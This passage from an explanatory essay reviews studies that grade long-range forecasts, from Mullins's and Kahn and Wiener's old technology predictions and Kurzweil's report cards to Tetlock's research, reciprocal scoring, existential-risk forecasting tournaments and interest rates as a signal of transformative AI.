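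| How to count Mullins's forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Checked forecasts, event within the time window | 35% |
| The same, with the eight dropped forecasts as failures | 34% |
| Checked forecasts, event at any date (12 extreme cases left out) | 56% |
| All 761, with every unchecked forecast as a failure | 20% |
| All 761, with every unchecked forecast as a success | 63% |

(Mullins's tables don't quite agree with each other. Some add up to 152 successes, which the table above uses, and others to 147.)

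The last two rows are only limits, because the unchecked forecasts were probably neither all right nor all wrong. The third row counts forecasts as correct even if their timing was early or late, which adds about 20 points.

The study left out more vague statements than the eight forecasts it dropped, because its rules treat "may", "could" and "possible" as a probability of 40–60%, and therefore as no forecast. The researchers did not report how many such statements the 16 documents contained. They counted "likely" and "probably" as "will", so a writer who meant 65% was scored the same as one who was certain. They also read "few" as 3, "significant" growth as more than 15%, and "substantial" growth as more than 30%. Even with these rules, 41% of the forecasts they checked needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

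In a later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser complains that Mullins's team read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which counted against some forecasters. A 1975 report said that the American stations for communicating with deep space would have a particular set of antennas in 1985. They did, but the team marked the forecast wrong because the antennas had been in place since 1972. The team also marked wrong a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but it had passed 55% in 1985, just outside the time window.

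Other forecasts were so vague that they seemed to describe technology that already existed. A 1964 report predicted that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon that one person could carry. The bazooka, which dates from 1942, already fit that description, so the researchers evaluating the forecast assumed that they had misunderstood it.

Albright's judges rated all 100 forecasts. They disagreed most about loosely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", and agreed most about plain ones, such as satellites that broadcast directly to people's homes. A forecast that split the judges could hardly average 2, so vagueness probably lowered Kahn and Wiener's score, whereas in most other gradings it helps the forecaster.

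Fye and colleagues rated how much interpretation each forecast needed. Forecasts from government documents needed the most, but they succeeded about as often as those from other sources. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 is an average of experts' assessments, and such an average can hide vagueness. If graders can give partial credit, a set of forecasts that are each about three-quarters right gets the same score as a set in which three out of four are exactly right and the fourth is entirely wrong.

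### Why the studies teach so little

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He thinks it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, and the first of his reasons is that the predicted events are vague.

Some precise forecasts are impossible to check because nobody collected the right data. Researchers could not settle a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, because their two sources disagreed substantially and one counted people only from age 15. Other forecasts could not be checked because they were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed on the target date.

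Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener were more explicit than most. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of their 100 innovations had "a great likelihood" of arriving, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities from 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 more than 83%, and that they were hugely overconfident.

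We can score these forecasts by imputing probabilities to them, as Lehner and colleagues did for intelligence reports. If Kahn and Wiener gave every forecast a 90% probability and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.90, much worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by giving even odds. Their forecasts about computers and communication, 80% of which came true, would have scored 0.34. They might object to this calculation, since they wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

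Most studies have no baseline either. Mullins did compare forecasts with a random guess, which succeeds 21% of the time, but the comparison has two problems. The first is that the statistical test looked only for methods that did significantly worse than guessing. Expert forecasts succeeded just 17% of the time, but there were too few of them for the difference to be significant, and Mullins concluded that all the methods beat guessing.

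The second problem is that the time window widens with the length of the forecast, from three years on either side for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year forecast, which makes long-range forecasts easier to get right by luck. By Mullins's own formula, a random guess succeeds about 12% of the time at ten years and about 31% of the time, on average, at 21 to 36 years. The actual forecasts succeeded 34% and 36% of the time, respectively. Mullins found no time frame more accurate than another, but the forecasts' lead over guessing shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 5.

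Forecasters had little reason to try hard, because they seldom expected anyone to check their forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises went back to see how accurate the forecasts were. Few exercises had several people compete on the same questions, so graders usually can't tell whether a forecaster was skilled or had an easy subject.

Mullins found that 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, published in 1964 by the research institute RAND, so the difference may only reflect that that report's forecasts were poor. This makes it hard to recommend one method over the other.

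### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

In 2022, two writers graded the forecasts of people known for thinking about the future. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, thought their record looked fine, but Dan Luu, a programmer, thought it was terrible.

Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. A research firm, Arb, collected predictions from about a third of their non-fiction and marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky's percentages leave out the last group. The table also shows each writer's score if those predictions all counted as wrong and if they all counted as right.

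| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score if left out | Score if wrong | Score if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that AI will transform humanity, scored 7% for accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Luu found the predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, mostly too vague to score.

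Near misses explain only part of the gap. Even if all of them count as wrong, the science fiction writers score 28–40%, several times as much as Luu's futurists. (They matter more in small groups. Asimov's predictions about what technology could do score 73% without the near misses and 48% if they count as wrong.)

A bigger difference is what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as right a passage saying that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". It also gave full marks to a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Luu would have scored neither, because neither would be wrong if nothing happened. He also leaves out some forecasts that an existing trend, such as concern about pollution, will grow somewhat. Mullins's rules would have excluded the first passage too, because it says "may".

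Missing dates probably helped the science fiction writers as well. Most of their predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Of the 458 predictions in the table, only 25 were difficult technology forecasts with a definite date. Eleven of those were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous or near misses.

Luu's own grading shows how much a score can depend on reading predictions exactly as written. He gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions made in 2004, but would give him 7 or 8 if Yegge got credit for being right about the direction of change, as futurists often do.

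They also disagree about what a good score is. Karnofsky thinks a hit rate of about half is impressive if the predictions weren't obvious, and he wasn't interested in how confident the writers were. He had Arb rate each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. Of the difficult predictions, rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17, again excluding near misses. But the graders were guessing, decades later, what people would have found surprising at the time. A survey of engineers in 1964 would have been much better evidence, but nobody seems to have done one.

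Luu thinks Kurzweil's successes tended to be his dull predictions, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse. A forecaster who makes 40 safe predictions and 22 wild ones, and gets only seven of the safe ones right, shouldn't get credit for boldness. Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people with extreme views, but a method that always bets on nothing dramatic happening can't foresee a dramatic change.

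Luu's standard is better for judging whether a particular futurist's claims are reliable, because it doesn't reward loose wording. It is less fair for judging futurists in general. As a reader commented under *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, Luu throws out every prediction that says "may" and then criticises futurists for being too certain. The predictions that remain are bound to look more certain than the whole set. Karnofsky concludes that thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, which could be true even if Luu's scores are correct. But without a baseline, neither of them can show how much of a 40% hit rate is due to foresight.

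### Kurzweil's three report cards

Several groups have graded the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. By his own count, 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late, for a combined score of 86%.

Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong, organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, graded 172 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2009. They could mark each one true, weakly true, undecided, weakly false or false. According to Karnofsky, there were about as many on the true side as on the false side, so at most about half came out true or weakly true. The two sets of predictions are not identical, but they overlap heavily, and Kurzweil gave himself at least 35 percentage points more than the volunteers did. (The volunteers' marks are rough. Armstrong graded all 172, one other person graded about two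 thirds, and nobody else did half.)

Counting predictions that came true late accounts for only 8 of Kurzweil's 86 points. Doing so isn't unreasonable, since Mullins would also accept a ten-year forecast that came true two years late. Most of the difference must come from what Kurzweil was willing to call "correct".

A second round of volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019, and the results were much worse. About 52% of their votes were "false" and 12% were "true". Luu objects to adding up all the votes, because the volunteers didn't all grade the same predictions. He wants a verdict on each prediction first. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* tries four ways of getting one from the same votes, where 1 means true and 5 means false.

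| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions called true, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average vote below 1.5 | 3 |
| Middle vote is "true" | 6 |
| Average vote below 2 | 8 |
| Most common vote is "true" | 14 |

Luu uses the first rule, which gives Kurzweil 3%. But averaging pulls every disputed prediction towards the middle of the scale, so it reduces the number of clear failures as well as clear successes. Only 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30%, averaged 4.5 or worse, although 52% of all votes were "false". The low score for truth partly reflects disagreement among the volunteers.

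One of the disputed predictions was that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be very effective and widely used. The most common vote was "true", but many volunteers voted 4 or 5, and the average was about 2.5, so the result depends on how the votes are combined. Luu marked the prediction correct. The volunteers probably had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. Predicting the number of deaf people with implants would have avoided this problem.

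Luu's 7% comes from a different list, which he took from Wikipedia. He scored 59 predictions and found four right. He notes that someone could argue for including three more, which would make it seven out of 62, or 11%. Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are scores for different sets of predictions, but no plausible choice of sample would close a gap that wide.

A forecaster can also keep making a failed prediction by moving its date. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil expected this by 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted.

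### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a study of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Only 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI, so nearly two thirds were too vague to include in the analysis. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single date. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

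People often cited this result as a reason to ignore AI forecasts. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the database ends before most of the progress that current forecasts are based on. It also measured agreement more than accuracy, since many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012.

Some of those dates have passed. Someone who predicted in 2005 that human-level AI was 20 years away was predicting it for 2025, when AI systems were better than most people at many intellectual tasks and worse at others. Whether the prediction came true depends on what the person meant by "human-level", which the date alone doesn't specify.

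### Forecasts over 25 years

All these studies started with old forecasts that nobody had designed for scoring. Tetlock instead wrote questions for experts so that he could score their answers, and some of the questions required forecasts 25 years ahead.

When Tetlock published the first results of his forecasting study in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due, so "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. According to Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review, the typical gap between experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for short-term forecasts and 16 for long-term ones. Experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13% in the long term, compared with about 14% and 13% for non-experts, so expertise made hardly any difference at the longer range.

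Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people have quoted this as a law of forecasting. These scores drop less than that suggests, though they weren't high to begin with.

His later tournament for US intelligence gave more encouraging evidence of skill. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at giving the correct outcome the higher probability. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and about as accurate as they were four months before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but a one-year record can't show what happens over 20 years.

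*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports on 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Most of the 25-year forecasts came due by 2022. The researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than generalists did, but specialists had no such advantage on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on the subjects where expertise hadn't helped in the short term.

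A simple baseline has a big advantage in forecasting things that seldom change. Suppose two out of 25 countries acquire nuclear weapons. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate and gave every country 8% would get an average Brier score of about 0.15. To beat that, a specialist has to know which countries are more likely to acquire them. Someone who gave 50% to four suspects, including the two that acquired the weapons, and 1% to the other 21 would score 0.08. Specialists can identify likely countries because a nuclear weapon requires reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build. Albright's trends in the cost of computing gave forecasters a similar early sign. Specialists have much less to go on when forecasting border changes, which often follow a sudden political collapse, such as that of the Soviet Union.

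The specialists' advantage also depended on very few events. Tetlock and his co-authors recalculated the results and found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

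## What can be scored when the outcome is decades away?

Tetlock's experts also made a few forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead, the last of which will come due in 2097 (*Long range subjective probability*, 2016), so neither he nor the experts can expect to see those scores.

Even waiting for the outcome might reveal little about which forecast was better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, the expert's Brier score will be 0.0072 and the superforecaster's 0.0002, both close to the perfect score of 0. Survival is 94% likely on one forecast and 99% likely on the other, so if humanity survives, a reader who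 initially trusted both equally should be only 51% confident in the superforecaster's number.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that distant outcomes are hard to judge because feedback is slow and good proxies are difficult to find. Market prices are one possible proxy, since they already respond to what investors expect. Tournament organisers have also scored forecasters on nearer events that bear on the distant one, or on how well they predict what other skilled forecasters will say.

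### Clusters of short-range questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose breaking each distant scenario into a cluster of short-range questions whose answers show early on whether the world is heading toward it. Their example is RAND's four futures for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Like a forecast of utopia or dystopia, these cover almost every outcome, so policymakers can't learn from them what to expect.

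Scoblic and Tetlock suggest three questions for the triumphant future. Will China control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, on 31 December 2020? Will China's GDP grow by more than 10% in 2023? When will its state broadcaster have a bigger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America, which the US government funds? The forecasts can be useful before the answers are known. If the best forecasters raise their estimate from 10% to 20% that China will take the island, the US Navy has an immediate warning. If every forecast in the cluster moves the same way, the government may need a new strategy.

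Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Both results count against the triumphant scenario, but only slightly, because the events that would have supported it were unlikely anyway. The broadcasting question is now a poorer test. In March 2025 the US government put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave and most of its broadcasts stopped, so the Chinese network could win that comparison without China having triumphed. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend diverse questions partly so that one odd result can't decide the matter.

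US intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the early 1960s, when they watched for large troop movements that might precede an attack. Precise questions improve on such lists because nobody can argue afterwards about what "large" meant. But people still have to pick the right signs, and they are not very good at it. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a statistical analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, showing that diplomats often misjudged which events would matter.

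### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic search for early signs of a distant outcome. Interviewers spoke for about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked for the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030, 2050 or 2070 would change this probability a lot. Each answer became a branch of a tree, ending in a new probability of that outcome.

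The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped narrow the list to 13, and then about 20 minutes on each of those. They estimated how likely the event was and what they would estimate the extinction risk to be if it happened. The researchers combined these two numbers with the forecaster's current estimate of the risk to calculate the question's "value of information", or how much the answer would be expected to change that estimate. The value is low when the event is almost impossible, however shocking it would be, or when it is likely but would not change the estimate.

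The highest-rated question, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffectual response, would resolve about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The researchers also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. One was about a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. That question would resolve 0.27% of the uncertainty. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. People tend to forecast events that are interesting in themselves, but these events often provide little information about the more distant future.

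### How far one indicator should move a forecast

One of the 2030 questions ranked first among both superforecasters and experts. It asks whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or by keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. Bayes' rule shows how much the answer should matter. If U is the ultimate event and C is the indicator,

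P(U given C) = P(U) × P(C given U) / P(C).

The fraction at the end is the indicator's probability in a world heading for the ultimate event, divided by its overall probability. It is 1.9 using the experts' average forecasts and 13.4 using the superforecasters'. Suppose both groups give the indicator a 5% chance (my figure, for illustration).

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from AI now | 16.8% | 0.25% |
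| Risk if the indicator happens | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| Risk if it doesn't happen | 16.0% | 0.09% |

The last row follows from the other two because the present forecast must equal the average of the two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. For the experts, 0.05 × 31.9 + 0.95 × 16.0 is 16.8. A forecaster whose two future forecasts are both higher than the present one should raise the present one.

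The groups also disagree about whether a warning of this kind would come before a disaster. With a fraction of 13.4, the superforecasters think there is a 67% chance that it would, so if 2030 passed without one, they would cut their estimate of the risk by about two thirds. The experts put that chance at only 9.5%. They think AI could easily wipe out humanity without first locking people out of their bank accounts, so their estimate would hardly change.

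But if both groups give the indicator a 5% chance, they get the same score whether or not it happens, even though their views of the next 75 years are very different. To separate two long-range forecasters, a scorer needs an early event to which they give different probabilities, and such events are scarce. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range indicators.

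The rankings are shaky. Only four to six experts answered each question, and one person's strong opinion helped put the top question first. As a check on their screening, the researchers included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the list. The experts rated one of these, about AI systems that make purchases on their own, second among the 2030 questions. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the researchers can't separate the effect of worry from the effect of forecasting skill. The forecasters also predicted only how they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether those predictions were right.

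Anyone can now forecast the best of these questions on Metaculus, whose *Conditional Trees* (2024) series closes in July 2100.

Finding good indicators by interview takes a lot of work, which AI may reduce. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but the first open problem on his list is whether they can make conditional forecasts. The institute already collects such forecasts through its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each week, several AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe and how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

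### Scoring forecasters against each other

The other proxy is reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasts without using any events. Organisers split skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century or how many lives a policy would have saved.

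A prize for agreement gives forecasters a reason to seek the truth only if enough of them are known to be conscientious, so the organisers recruit people with strong records. Suppose that Anna, Bob and Charlie win money only if they all give the same answer about pandemic deaths. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, since anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

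Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster who reports f loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²,

plus the cost of the effort. Here θ is the true answer and f̄ is the average of everyone else's reports. The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is set by the size of the prize. The best report is an average of the forecaster's estimate of the truth and their guess about the others' reports, weighted by α and π. If everybody has independent, unbiased evidence, the forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as their own estimate, so they report it honestly. A bigger prize makes it worth gathering better evidence.

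In practice, much of the evidence is not independent. Suppose everyone has read the same article, which puts a risk at 10%, and you have private evidence pointing to 30%. You trust both equally, so you believe 20%. You expect the other team's private evidence to point to about 20% on average, and you expect them to combine it with the article's 10%. Your best guess of their median is therefore 15%, so you score better by moving your report from 20% towards 15%. If everybody reasons this way, the reports move towards the article's 10%, and only the forecasters' regard for the truth stops them from reaching it. Because forecasters are scored against the other team's median, they also lose no money for an error that both teams share.

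To deal with private evidence, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all 50 members of the other team miss it is only 0.5%. Sharing information this way works for facts that anyone could find, but it doesn't help someone who has an unusual but correct interpretation of facts that everybody knows. A forecaster who foresees a radical change decades ahead is likely to be in that position.

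### The evidence for reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney, all due to resolve at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

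The researchers measured errors on a scale where lower is better and the lottery group's average is 0. The median error was −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes on a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty. So people try about as hard when they have to predict a good panel's answers as when they have to predict actual outcomes.

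The panel's 17 superforecasters had a median error of −0.87, far better than any of the three groups, so people who came closer to the panel's forecasts also tended to come closer to the truth. For an outcome in 2100, though, nobody knows whether the panel is any better than the people trying to match it.

The second study shows that close agreement between forecasters may not mean they are right. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 different policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of the rankings agree with later research, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters also thought that a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives of any single policy, and later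 studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though governments mostly imposed looser ones.

The same forecasters' median forecast was about 280,000 US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. Someone who had predicted 300,000 deaths for 2021 would have lost money under reciprocal scoring.

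In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

### The tournament of 2022

The institute combined these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions, ranging from AI test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, which the organisers then merged into mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, each team read another team's arguments before making its final forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

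The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The gap was widest on AI. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuading others.

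Some of this gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Several participants who commented on the institute's announcement said they had lost motivation, and one said feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Tiny probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages.

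By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

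| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

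On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity was more expensive than either group predicted, and the experts had predicted a lower price than the superforecasters. The experts seem to have expected more technological change of every kind, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

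Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend baseline.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate quarter.

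Reciprocal scoring gave a different answer, as the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If that skill indicates good judgement, the sceptics deserve more trust. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this assumption is more accurate for people with common views. Since views about risk were not linked to real accuracy, the result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

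The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does say so, the experts' log score will be −2.4 and the superforecasters' −4.6, which would be a real difference, but based on one man's opinion.

### The expert panel on AI

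The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and will run for three years. Some of its surveys work like question clusters. For the fourth, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute chose questions to test one idea, that AI will speed up its own development.

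Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The disagreement is useful because scoring can't distinguish between forecasters who all make the same forecast.

AI has moved faster than the panel expected on two questions where the outcome is already clear or nearly so. For one of them, panelists predicted in spring 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by the research group METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before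 the survey had closed. Most of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. The panel's forecasts of AI's eventual impact have also risen.

The other question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast of 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.32, but that score doesn't reflect how wrong the timing was. Someone who spread the 60% evenly over 2026 to 2040 gave only 4% to 2026, and would score 1.84 on a question about that year.

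Neither result shows that the panel is generally too cautious. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, and a record can only go up. Early results will therefore always make forecasters look too pessimistic about progress, and events that fail to happen will count in their favour only at the deadline. The deadlines for the panel's forecasts of disaster are a long way off. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at only 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

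The panel has also had trouble with questions that its own members will settle. One asked panelists to predict how other panelists would choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. A forecast that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will, or from someone who sees a one in four chance that everyone will, so it can't be read as a 25% chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed out the confusion, the institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*. Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, objected that panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios and couldn't answer "none of these". The scenarios didn't cover every outcome, and a panelist who expected AI to stall completely had to vote for slow progress.

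## Do the two extremes imply anything that can be checked today?

The price of a 30-year government bond depends partly on what investors expect over about the same period as the expert panel's forecasts of disaster. If utopia and extinction would both move that price in the same direction, then a forecast of "one or the other" has a consequence that people can look for now.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect either extreme have less reason to save, which raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 gains little from saving for that year, and someone who expects to be dead by then gains nothing. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. The three made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 and developed it that November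 in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

Share prices are a poorer guide because the two extremes don't push them the same way. Extinction would make shares worthless. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

### The equation

A standard model in economics links the real rate r to four things:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V.

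Here ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer having things now, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The expected yearly growth in what people consume is g, and V is the variance of that growth, which measures how uncertain people are about it. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is one, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if γ is two it is worth a quarter as much. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. (Chow and colleagues use the inverse of γ and include extinction risk in impatience.)

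They assume growth of 30% a year in the explosive case. If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is one, and there is no uncertainty or extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

Extinction risk should raise real interest rates, because borrowers are less likely to have to repay. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at a real rate of 0%, you will repay $5 on average, so you should borrow. Borrowing stops being attractive only at a rate of 100%, when you would owe $20 if you survived. For small risks, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the rate. Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade comes to at least 1% a year. If investors agreed with the low end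 of that forecast, real rates would be about one point higher.

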